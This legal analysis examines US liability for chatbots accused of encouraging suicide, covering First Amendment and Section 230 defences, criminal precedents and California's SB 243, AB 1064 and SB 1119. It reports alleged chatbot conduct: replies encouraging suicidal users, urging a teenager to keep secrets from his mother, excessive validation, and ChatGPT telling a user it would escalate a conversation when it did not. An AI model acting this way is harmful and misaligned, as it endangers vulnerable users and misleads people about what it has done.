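A New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law by misleading people about how safe its platforms were for children. The state did not have to prove what had caused any one child's injury, and the states now suing OpenAI for deception may not have to either.

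## Deciding whether the words are protected or criminal

A family can prove fault, a defect and causation and still lose, because the First Amendment may protect what the chatbot wrote. A company can raise this defence even though the amendment restrains government and most of these suits are between private parties. The Supreme Court held in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) that a court order to pay damages for speech counts as a government restriction on it. Plaintiffs can answer that a chatbot's output isn't speech in the constitutional sense, or that it falls into one of the few categories of speech that states may punish. Several plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of a crime.

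### The free-speech defence at its strongest

The First Amendment has no general exception for dangerous speech. States may punish incitement, threats, fraud and a few other narrow categories of speech. Encouraging suicide is not among them, and in 2011 the Supreme Court refused to add violent video games sold to children. Character Technologies relied on this when it asked the court to dismiss Megan Garcia's suit. Calvert (2025), in *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?*, writes that "a mountain of case-law precedent" supports the company. Judges have regularly dismissed negligence and product liability claims over speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide or homicide. The California ruling for Ozzy Osbourne belongs to the same line of cases.

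The company also relied on its users' right to receive speech, which can exist even if the speaker has no rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The Court based its decision on the rights of the American readers, not the foreign publishers. A Character.AI user could similarly claim a right to read an interactive tragedy, regardless of who or what wrote it. Calvert points out that this argument lets a judge avoid deciding whether the chatbot or its creators are speaking.

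Liability might also discourage companies from allowing lawful conversations. A novelist may want help writing a character's suicide note. A widow may want to understand why her husband killed himself, and a terminally ill Californian may want to discuss assisted dying, which is legal there. If a company can't predict which of these conversations could lead to a verdict against it, its safest course is to avoid the subject.

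This defence is strongest when a verdict would punish the expression of an idea. ChatGPT allegedly persuaded Mathias Habib that life is suffering, for example, which many philosophers have also believed. The defence is weaker when a chatbot is replying to one person who has just said he is about to kill himself. A song or film reaches everyone in the same form, so liability for one person's death would make it risky to sell the work to anybody. OpenAI could stop ChatGPT from praising one man's plan to kill himself without withholding any idea from other users.

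### What the *Garcia* court decided

The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let Character Technologies argue that its users had a right to the chatbot's output, rejecting Garcia's objection that the companies couldn't invoke other people's rights. People can normally assert only their own rights in court, but judges often let sellers assert their customers' rights. The court compared Character Technologies to a beer vendor who had challenged an Oklahoma law that set a higher drinking age for men than for women.

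That right helps only if the output is speech, and the court was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. It said the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech." They had compared the Characters to figures in video games and to people talking on social media, both of which have First Amendment protection, and the court wanted to know how the chatbot resembled them. Video games are protected because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music, so the defendants needed to show that a chatbot's output was expressive too.

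The court drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies moderate posts. Barrett agreed with the majority that a platform's selection of posts is expression, but wondered whether this would always hold when AI does the selecting. If a company decides to exclude a certain opinion and writes an algorithm to do it, the algorithm carries out a human choice. If the company asks a language model to remove whatever is "hateful" and leaves the meaning of that word to the model, perhaps no person has chosen to exclude any particular view. The *Garcia* court thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second situation, since nobody at the company chose what the Daenerys Character would write to Sewell Setzer.

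The court left open whether chatbot output is protected. The companies could raise the issue again once there was evidence, but the case settled before they could do so.

### Criticism of the ruling

Goldman calls the idea that there was no speech here "clearly, categorically, unambiguously wrong", because speech means stringing words together. He thinks the court could reasonably have asked who the speaker was. He adds that a concurrence isn't law, and that the court ignored a recent Illinois ruling in a suit against the maker of the game Roblox. The plaintiffs in that case had called the game addictive, and the judge answered that expression doesn't lose its protection because it is impactful.

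Goldman also criticises the companies' defence. By relying on users' rights, the companies avoided saying who had written the words, so they could still argue that they were not publishers. But they gave up some of their best First Amendment arguments and had to defend a listener's right to receive messages that he was allegedly addicted to and allegedly used to harm himself.

Another weakness of the concurrence as support for the ruling is that Barrett was asking whether a company expresses itself through its software, while the *Garcia* defendants were asserting the rights of readers. *Lamont* suggests that readers can have rights even when the speaker has none. But the propaganda in *Lamont* had human authors who meant something by it, so protecting words that no one intended would go a step further.

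Courts will probably apply the First Amendment to chatbot replies for at least some purposes. If a state banned chatbots from criticising its governor, few judges would say the First Amendment was irrelevant. It is harder to decide whether a reply that encourages suicide falls within an exception to First Amendment protection.

A Supreme Court decision has since weakened one of Goldman's objections. He wrote in May 2025 that, until courts said otherwise, the First Amendment barred the government from requiring apps to check users' ages, so an app could not be defective for lacking such checks. A month later, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify age. That decision concerned sexual material, so it helps Garcia's complaint about sexual conversations more than complaints about suicide.

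### When words lose their protection

Incitement is the best-known exception to First Amendment protection. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked at a rally about taking revenge. It held that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it.

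A reply sent minutes before a death could easily count as imminent. The other parts of the test are harder for families to meet. They would have to show that someone directed the words towards causing the death. Suicide is also hard to call "lawless action" because it is not a crime in American states.

A second exception covers speech integral to a crime, such as a robber's demand for money. This exception also requires an underlying crime. If that crime consists only of the speech itself, the exception becomes circular, because a legislature could remove protection from any opinion by making it illegal to express.

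The third possibility is instructions meant to help someone commit a crime. In 1993 a contract killer murdered three people in Maryland after studying *Hit Man*, a manual published by Paladin Press. The victims' relatives sued, and in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment did not bar their claim that the publisher had aided the murders. The court distinguished the book's detailed instructions from abstract advocacy.

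To get an early ruling, however, Paladin made the unusual concession that the court could assume it had intended murderers to use the book. The court suggested that without such intent, which no chatbot company will concede, the First Amendment might protect a publisher that merely knew or could foresee that someone would misuse its information.

OpenAI is making a related argument in Florida. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the Florida State University shooting, saying that chatbots aren't liable when people use factual information to commit crimes. The argument is persuasive when thousands of people ask the same question innocently, but less so once a user has stated his purpose.

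### Two people whose words led to convictions

The closest human precedents come from Minnesota and Massachusetts. William Melchert-Dinkel, a Minnesota nurse, sought out suicidal people online, posed as a suicidal young woman, and made suicide pacts he did not intend to keep. Two of the people he wrote to killed themselves, an Englishman in 2005 and an 18-year-old Canadian student in 2008. A judge convicted him under a state law against intentionally advising, encouraging or assisting another person's suicide.

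In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), the Minnesota Supreme Court reversed the convictions. It held that the state could not punish advising or encouraging suicide, because a ban that broad would also cover general support for a right to die. The incitement exception did not apply, since suicide was legal in all the places involved, and the court rejected as circular the argument that Melchert-Dinkel's words were integral to a crime. But it upheld the ban on assisting suicide, and said that words could count as assistance if they enabled a person to commit suicide, for example by explaining how to do it. When the case returned to the trial court, the judge convicted him of assisting the Englishman's suicide, and an appeals court upheld that conviction.

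Minnesota later applied the same law to Final Exit Network, a right-to-die group. A jury convicted the group of assisting a 2007 suicide, and an appeals court affirmed the conviction in 2016. An organisation can therefore commit this crime, even through words. But in that case, human volunteers gave the instructions and knew what they were for.

Massachusetts went further by charging Michelle Carter with involuntary manslaughter, which in that state means causing a death through wanton or reckless conduct. Prosecutors used that charge because the state had no statute on encouraging suicide. Carter was 17 when her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, died by suicide in July 2014. She had urged him for days to go through with his plan. When he became frightened during the attempt and stopped, she told him by phone to continue, then listened and did not call for help.

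The state's highest court upheld her conviction in *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019). It reasoned that the manslaughter law forbids reckless killing by any means and isn't aimed at speech, so her words were integral to a crime that did not consist of speech alone. It distinguished her conduct from comforting or supporting someone facing a difficult end-of-life decision. The US Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal.

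The two rulings would lead to different results for ChatGPT's alleged replies. In Minnesota, its remark to Adam Raine that he did not owe his parents survival would count as encouragement, which the state can't punish. The technical information it allegedly gave him would come closer to assistance. It is doubtful that its offer to help with a letter to his parents would count as assistance, because a letter does not enable anyone to die.

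In Massachusetts, timing and pressure would matter more. The trial judge in Carter's case based the conviction on her final instruction and her failure to get help, not her earlier messages. Zane Shamblin's last four hours with ChatGPT most resemble that case, if the transcripts confirm his parents' account. But Carter knew Roy, and she had a chance to stop when he became afraid. A court would have to find that people at OpenAI who had never heard of Shamblin were comparably reckless.

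Neither decision binds judges in California, and both concern criminal punishment, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. English law faces fewer constitutional obstacles and makes it a crime to encourage suicide or serious self-harm.

### California's crime of encouraging suicide

Under section 401 of California's Penal Code, anyone who "deliberately aids, advises, or encourages another to commit suicide" commits a felony. The Volokh Conspiracy reports that four of the original eight ChatGPT cases allege a violation of this section, those over the deaths of Amaurie Lacey, Zane Shamblin, Joshua Enneking and Joseph Ceccanti. The Shamblins also allege manslaughter, while the Raines allege neither crime.

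These are civil suits, so nobody can go to prison as a result. The plaintiffs use the criminal law to show negligence per se, meaning negligence shown by the breach of a statute meant to prevent that kind of harm. In California, the court presumes that a defendant was careless if four conditions hold:

- The defendant violated a statute.
- The violation caused the injury.
- The injury was of the kind the statute was meant to prevent.
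- The victim was someone the statute was meant to protect.

The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done.

If the families prove that OpenAI breached section 401 and that the breach contributed to the deaths, the last two conditions should give them little trouble, because the section exists to prevent suicides. The obstacle is the first condition, proving the breach. Families would use section 401 to make negligence easier to prove, but they would have to show that OpenAI acted deliberately, while an ordinary negligence claim requires them to show only that it was careless.

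The section also has a constitutional problem because it bans advising and encouraging, words that Minnesota's court struck from a similar law. California's appeals courts have reduced the problem by reading the section narrowly. In *In re Ryan N.* (2001), one court required active and intentional participation in the events leading to a particular suicide, and said that urging a hypothetical suicide was not enough. Shamblin's parents can argue that ChatGPT's repeatedly asking their son whether he was ready was participation. Tech Justice Law Project, which represents them, says ChatGPT also suggested that his childhood cat would be waiting for him after his death. A reply like that concerns a particular person's death and makes it more attractive.

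The manslaughter claim does not have to meet the "deliberately" requirement. Section 192(b) covers an unintended killing through a lawful act done "without due caution and circumspection". California courts require criminal negligence, which is recklessness or something close to it. A company can commit this crime. In 2020 the utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire that its equipment started.

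According to Tech Justice Law Project, the manslaughter allegation supports the claim of negligence per se. But it adds little to the negligence claim, because anyone who can prove criminal negligence has already proved ordinary carelessness. The allegation may be useful mainly for seeking punitive damages, which in California require proof of conduct such as consciously disregarding people's safety.

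### Whose intent counts when a model wrote the words

Section 401 is written as if the same person chose the words and wanted their effect. A chatbot's reply comes from a model, which nobody can sue or prosecute because it has no legal personality. The company's employees can form an intent, but they did not write the reply and probably never saw it.

Plaintiffs therefore look for intent in earlier human decisions, such as the design choices the Shamblins complain of. In the amended complaint for Allan Brooks, the Canadian who spent three weeks in a delusion, Tech Justice Law Project (2025) alleges that Sam Altman "knowingly accelerated" the launch of GPT-4o while "deliberately bypassing critical safety protocols." If that is true, Altman intended to launch early, but that doesn't by itself show that he intended anyone to come to harm.

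Injury law sometimes treats a person as intending a result that he knows is practically certain, even if he doesn't want it. The Restatement (Third) of Torts limits this rule to harm that the defendant knows will happen to a particular person or a small, local group. Without that limit, any carmaker could be treated as intending fatal crashes. A plaintiff could argue that OpenAI, with hundreds of millions of users, was practically certain that ChatGPT would encourage some of them to die, but that knowledge alone would not be enough under that limit. A company that knew about a particular user and let the conversation continue would be much closer to intent than one that knew only how often its chatbot failed.

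Garcia put the companies' state of mind at issue in several ways, but her suit didn't resolve it. The court dismissed her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress on other grounds, so it didn't need to decide whether the companies had acted intentionally or recklessly.

She also claimed negligence per se, based on a Florida law that makes it a crime to intentionally simulate sexual activity online for a viewer under 16. The court let the claim proceed because neither side had properly argued whether Sewell's chats with the Characters fit that description. Goldman asks how the defendants could have had the state of mind the statute requires, and the order does not address this.

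Her claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies required Google to have actual knowledge of wrongdoing, and the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida found that the complaint alleged enough to infer this. Google's researchers had studied the dangers of its models, and internal reports had allegedly shown that LaMDA was defective. Goldman objects that Google or Character Technologies might have fixed the problems later, but the court could not consider that possibility at that stage. Even if Google knew of a defect, that would not show that it wanted a user to die.

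Two rulings from 2026, neither about suicide, suggest that judges won't easily let a company disclaim responsibility for what its software does. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors said that scammers had used Meta's advertising tools to trick them into buying nearly worthless shares. Meta replied that it hadn't known what the advertisements contained because it relied heavily on automated review. Judge Richard Seeborg called this argument "confounding" and wrote that Meta had chosen to use software and could not now "claim it had no idea what was going on" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads*, 2026).

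This reasoning would help the Raines with the 377 flags that perhaps no OpenAI employee read. But Seeborg was describing advertisements so absurd that anyone would have seen through them at a glance, and many of the flags were weak. Eric Goldman complains in his blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) that the judge dealt superficially with when a machine "knows" something. He has a point, since companies use software to scan far more material than people could read.

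In the other case, the activist Robby Starbuck says that Google's Bard chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault, and that Google deliberately biased the model against him. He says he learned this from the chatbot. On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams of Delaware let his defamation suit continue. She called the theory sensational but would not reject it before any evidence was in, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

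A chatbot's account of its own programming is poor evidence of its maker's intent, as suggested by the Brooks case, in which ChatGPT said it would escalate the conversation but didn't. Families would do better to look for a record of a human decision. If staff knew that one of the chatbot's behaviours was encouraging suicidal users and kept it because it prolonged conversations, a jury could find recklessness, and a judge might have to consider whether that satisfies section 401. Without such a record, negligence and strict liability fit the facts better than a crime of deliberate encouragement.

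### Section 230 and text that a company's own model writes

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, may also protect companies. Under it, no provider of an online service shall "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a man posts a libel on Facebook, his victim can sue him but not Meta. According to Fortune, the law protected AOL in a 1997 case over defamatory posts and helped Facebook avoid a lawsuit about terrorism in 2020.

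Section 230's protection covers only other people's information. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information is a provider of it. OpenAI's model writes ChatGPT's replies, so OpenAI appears to be at least partly responsible for them. Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law as a congressman, agrees that it doesn't protect AI companies in this situation.

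Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the trade group Chamber of Progress, took the opposing view, arguing that users should bear the responsibility because the output depends entirely on what they ask for. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* reports that she conceded this would be hard to prove in court. Her argument is also hard to reconcile with the words "in part". Adam Raine's messages influenced ChatGPT's replies, but that would make him at most their co-author.

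A company might also say that its model only remixes other people's writing from its training data. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that this defense should fail when a false statement did not exist until the chatbot produced it. It cites law professor Eugene Volokh's observation that people also speak by rearranging words they have encountered before, and are still liable for libel. The same reasoning applies to Adam, a suicidal boy whose chatbot told him that his brother had met only part of him, because that statement was not copied from any website.

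The argument about users is most appealing when someone has worked hard to defeat a safeguard. Miers told Reason that liability is hard to justify when a company has taken reasonable precautions and the user deliberately gets around them, and OpenAI makes a similar argument about Adam. That is a good reason to find that the company wasn't negligent, but it doesn't show that someone else wrote the reply.

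*Bouck* is the most relevant ruling of 2026. A Meta tool used generative AI to rewrite advertisers' text. When a Reuters journalist tested it by asking for an advertisement about earning 10 percent a week, it added lines about no longer living paycheck to paycheck. On 24 March, Judge Seeborg refused to dismiss the suit under Section 230. He wrote that the scammers had supplied the inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta."

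On the same day, he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a suit over a similar fraud, because the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' advertisements. Section 230 covers spreading other people's content. Goldman reads the two rulings as suggesting that Section 230 has limited application when a model produces something new instead of repeating what it was given. A chatbot's reply to a suicidal user is an even clearer case of new content than the advertisements in *Bouck*, where a human fraudster at least proposed the message.

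In June, Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* for a different reason. He held that if the false statements were Meta's own, the suit was really about securities fraud, and federal law barred the investors from bringing it under state law. Eric Goldman's blog calls this a familiar switch, in which the argument that defeats Section 230 later defeats the claim. The securities rule has no bearing on suicide cases, but Seeborg is also the judge in *Lyons*, the federal suit over the murder-suicide in Connecticut, so he may have to apply his Section 230 reasoning to ChatGPT.

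Other rulings depend on what the AI did. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, contrasts *Bouck* with *Ryan v. X Corp.*, a 2024 decision from the same federal district. *Ryan* held that a platform does not lose its protection by using generative AI to moderate posts. The two decisions are consistent because a model that removes posts is not writing them.

Courts have also been narrowing Section 230 for social media. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts rejected Meta's Section 230 defence to claims that Instagram's design harms children (Crowell & Moring, *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims*, 2026). On 10 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *section 230*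 archive, objects that the law was valuable mainly because it ended weak cases early. A company that expects to win on Section 230 may now have to pay for more litigation first.

Industry lawyers have noticed the trend, including Munger, Tolles & Olson and Quinn Emanuel, which both defended the *Garcia* suit. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) says that courts seem increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI, at least on a motion to dismiss. Quinn Emanuel sees a change in how plaintiffs frame their claims rather than a wholesale retreat from Section 230. No court appears to have decided yet whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's reply to a suicidal user.

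A company that raises both defences also risks contradicting itself, because Section 230 requires it to argue that the words are someone else's, while claiming a speaker's rights under the First Amendment requires it to argue that they are its own. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court relied on *Moody* to hold that a platform's recommendations were its own expression and therefore not protected by Section 230. A company can avoid the contradiction by relying on users' right to receive speech, as Character Technologies did, because that argument does not require it to identify the speaker.

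Families face the opposite risk. To defeat Section 230, they will argue that OpenAI created the words, and OpenAI can then answer that its own words are speech protected by the First Amendment. Families could still rely on the exceptions to that protection and on their complaints about design.

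## Checking the statutes written for chatbots

The rules on negligence, defective products and free speech are older than chatbots, but legislators have begun to write rules for chatbots specifically. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 American states this year. To stop chatbots from encouraging suicide, a legislature can require companies to have a safety procedure, ban any chatbot capable of encouraging it, or list the replies that companies must try to prevent. California's legislature has passed a bill of each kind, though the governor vetoed the ban.

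### A required procedure: SB 243

SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning those that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on how its maker advertises it. In *Adam's Law* (2026), an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, Eichen and Leong therefore expect the act to cover some general-purpose chatbots. It exempts a bot used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but OpenAI would find it hard to argue that people use ChatGPT only for those.

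The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) prohibits a company from letting its chatbot engage with anyone, adult or child, unless the company maintains a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The company must publish details of the protocol, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service such as a hotline. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.

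It isn't clear whether a single harmful reply breaks this law. A company could argue that it maintained a protocol that failed once. A family could answer that a protocol that fails regularly is not one "for preventing" such replies. The act also doesn't address secrecy. If the chatbot that told the fifteen-year-old to confide only in it had displayed a hotline number above that reply, the company would probably have met its duty to refer him. None of the duties towards known minors would have covered the rest of the reply.

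Starting in July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued. The figure will have the same weakness as OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals for Adam Raine, because both leave out whatever else the chatbot wrote.

Anyone injured as a result of a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The minimum matters little after a death, when actual damages would be far higher. It could matter to a user whose loss is hard to price, depending on how violations are counted. The act doesn't define "violation," so if a company had no protocol for a year, someone who used its chatbot every day might claim $1,000 or $365,000.

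### A ban on capability: AB 1064

AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of behaviour. These included encouraging self-harm or suicidal ideation, discouraging a child from seeking help from a professional or an appropriate adult, and putting validation of the child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety, according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)*, 2025). California's attorney general could have sought $25,000 for each violation, and a harmed child could have sought punitive damages.

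AB 1064 used foreseeability differently from negligence law. In a negligence case, a family that proves the harm was foreseeable must still prove that the company acted unreasonably. Under the bill, a company would have broken the law by offering children a chatbot if it could foresee that the chatbot might behave in one of these ways, even rarely, and even if the company had been careful.

Almost any language model would have trouble meeting that standard, because it gives some probability to nearly every sentence. Suppose a company's tests find one forbidden reply in every 100,000 conversations, and children have a million conversations with its chatbot each day. From those tests, the company can foresee about ten such replies a day. Even the safest chatbots that Liao and colleagues tested produced some harmful replies. A court might have read "foreseeably" to mean more than barely possible,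 but a company could not have counted on that.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025, the day he signed SB 243. In his veto message, he called the interactions it targeted "abhorrent" but said its restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally lead to "a total ban" on minors' use of these products (California Legislature, *Governor's Veto*, 2025). He also wrote that teenagers need to learn to use AI safely. Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* describes aggressive lobbying by technology groups. One coalition, led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had asked for the veto in a letter objecting to the bill's "unreasonable knowledge standards" (CCIA, 2025).

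The coalition's best example was a question about losing weight. A sensible answer might help most teenagers but worsen another's eating disorder, which the chatbot couldn't take into account unless the user mentioned it. This is a good objection to the bill's provisions on eating and validation, but a weak one to its provision on suicide, since it's hard to see how encouragement to die could help any child. Limiting the bill to suicide would not have solved the problem of rare failures, though, because the bill would still have banned a capability.

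Connecticut has now adopted almost the same test. Its new law, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2026), prohibits AI companions for users under 18 "if it is reasonably foreseeable that" the companion "is capable of" encouraging self-harm or suicidal ideation, among other things. If companies shut out Connecticut's teenagers when the law takes effect in 2027, Newsom's prediction will look right. Companies may instead keep serving teenagers and argue in court that a very rare failure is not reasonably foreseeable.

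### A list of outputs: Adam's Law

In his veto message, Newsom promised to work on another bill. In early 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, jointly proposed a ballot measure. They dropped it after other child-safety groups criticised the measure and how they had pursued it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). SB 1119 built on that proposal. The Senate gave it final approval on 31 August 2026, and Newsom signed it on 10 September. Its short title is Adam's Law, presumably after Adam Raine.

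The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), defines four kinds of "covered harm" that a child's use of a companion chatbot might cause:

- physical or financial harm that is reasonably foreseeable
- psychological or emotional harm that is severe and reasonably foreseeable "to a reasonable child"
- a highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy
- unlawful discrimination

When the injury is psychological, companies can use the phrase "reasonable child" to argue that only an unusually fragile child would have suffered it. The phrase does not apply to physical harm, which includes death.

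The definition has less force than it once had. Earlier versions of the bill imposed a duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of a covered harm to a minor (CalMatters, 2026), but legislators removed that duty. The definition now mainly determines what a company must assess before it releases or substantially changes a chatbot, and which foreseeable risks it must take reasonable steps to reduce.

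A company that admits children must take "reasonable measures" to prevent its chatbot from producing 14 kinds of output, and this list is the part that most resembles the replies in the lawsuits. It includes encouraging self-harm or suicidal ideation, expressing romantic interest in the child, using disproportionate flattery, and discouraging the child from telling a professional or another suitable adult about a health or safety worry. The reply to the fifteen-year-old would fall under at least three items, because it discouraged him from telling his mother, claimed a special understanding of him and encouraged him to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

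The rule on confiding in adults covers only health and safety concerns. Another rule covers encouraging a child to get round parental controls or hide that he uses the chatbot. A chatbot that advised a girl not to tell her father about a bad exam mark would probably break neither rule, which seems sensible.

The phrase "reasonable measures" also makes this law much more forgiving than AB 1064. If a company trained, tested and monitored its model carefully, the model could produce a forbidden reply without the company breaking the law. Because the law lists the forbidden replies, a company can't claim that nobody had told it they were dangerous, so a family doesn't have to argue that point. But because the list specifies what a chatbot may not express, it is more open to a First Amendment challenge than a rule that requires a hotline number.

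Several other duties are more definite, so a court can check them without deciding what a sentence meant. Unless a parent changes the settings, the chatbot must not carry memories from one conversation to another, and a child may use it for no more than one hour at a time and two hours a day. The memory rules are looser for users aged 16 and 17. These limits address problems that plaintiffs say developed over months of conversation.

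The crisis rules are weaker than the version the Assembly committee described in June, which would have required companies to notify a linked parent within 12 hours by default when a child was at substantial risk. Under the final law, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm can notify the parent, give the child a quick way to connect to a crisis line, or do both. It does not have to tell the parent before harm occurs. If it learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years, which should preserve the evidence for the family.

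Companies must also determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections. Eichen and Leong note that many other states' protections apply only once a company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. Under California's proposed age-check rules, a company could not rely on a user simply typing in an age.

| | SB 243 | AB 1064 | SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Vetoed October 2025 | Signed September 2026; main duties begin July 2027 |
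| Who is protected | All users | Under-18s | Under-18s |
| Central duty | Maintain a suicide protocol | Offer children no chatbot foreseeably capable of listed harms | Take reasonable measures against listed outputs |
| Civil penalty | None in the act | $25,000 per violation | Per child, up to $5,000 for a negligent violation or $15,000 for an intentional one |
| Damages for the injured | Actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Actual and punitive | Actual |

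The penalties in Adam's Law are trivial for a large company if one child is affected, but a negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost $50 million. Only public prosecutors can seek these penalties. A child can sue over the crisis protocol, the default settings or the listed outputs, but not over a missing risk assessment. Emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. Legislators deleted an express right to punitive damages, but courts can still grant "any other relief" they consider proper. Lawyers will argue about whether that includes punitive damages.

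The law named after Adam is unclear about who can sue when the child has died. It gives the right to sue to a child who suffers actual harm, or to a parent acting on that child's behalf. Bereaved parents would probably have to bring the child's own claim through a survival action, or use the violation as evidence in a wrongful death suit.

SB 1119 also leaves a gap, because it repeals SB 243's special duties towards known minors from 1 January 2027 but its replacements do not begin until 1 July. The suicide protocol stays in force throughout and will remain the main protection for adults. That matters because three of the five people whose deaths led to the first coordinated ChatGPT cases were over 18.

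### Suicide and secrecy in other states

Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in California, New York and Hawaii are in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to follow a procedure for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to help.

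Besides a hotline number, Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require a way to escalate when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis. In Oregon, companies must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how the chatbot should respond when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. Oregon's rule fits the facts alleged in the Raine case better than SB 243 does, because Adam's parents say the chatbot gave him referrals and then continued the conversation. Oregon also lets individuals sue for $1,000 per violation (Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Connecticut's law has similar wording about clinical practice but doesn't define it, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* points out that companies may not know what is enough to comply.

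Washington has the plainest rule on secrecy. Companies must take reasonable measures against manipulative techniques that prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. According to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, these techniques include "encouraging minors to withhold information from parents or trusted adults". The rule is not limited to information about health and safety, but it applies only where the secrecy helps to prolong the relationship.

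The House-passed version of the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) treats a violation as an unfair practice under the state's Consumer Protection Act. Private plaintiffs under that act must show an injury to their business or property, and Washington's courts have held that this excludes personal injury. A family could perhaps recover subscription fees under the act, but it would need an ordinary negligence or product liability claim to recover for a death.

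Colorado requires companies to take reasonable measures against replies that simulate emotional dependence or isolation from real-world support. In August 2026 the state's attorney general proposed rules for judging those measures by factors such as whether effective safeguards were available and how well the company tested, monitored and fixed its product. Tobey and colleagues think the final rules could influence courts elsewhere, since no other state has offered comparable guidance. The rules would help a careful company, which could show its test records instead of explaining why one reply went wrong.

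These laws apply only to chatbots that fit their definitions, so a strict duty is of little use to a family if the chatbot their child used isn't covered. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write state rules that exempt some of their key products.

### Bills in Congress

No federal statute deals specifically with chatbots that encourage suicide. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. As introduced, it would bar companies from providing AI companions to minors and require them to verify users' ages. It would also make it a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $100,000, to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it encourages suicide or self-harm. Recklessness is easier to prove than the deliberate encouragement that California's Penal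 Code requires, so prosecutors would have less need to show that a person intended what the chatbot said.

The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal claim for defective ones. That would answer the question on which California's trial judges have disagreed. Tobey and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that Congress was still considering multiple chatbot proposals, and neither bill appears to have become law by early December. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

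### States as plaintiffs

State governments have sued chatbot companies without waiting for the new statutes. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, and eight more states sued OpenAI in October. Of the nine states suing OpenAI, only Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have passed companion chatbot laws, and none of those laws is in force yet, so the suits rely mainly on older laws against unfair or deceptive business practices.

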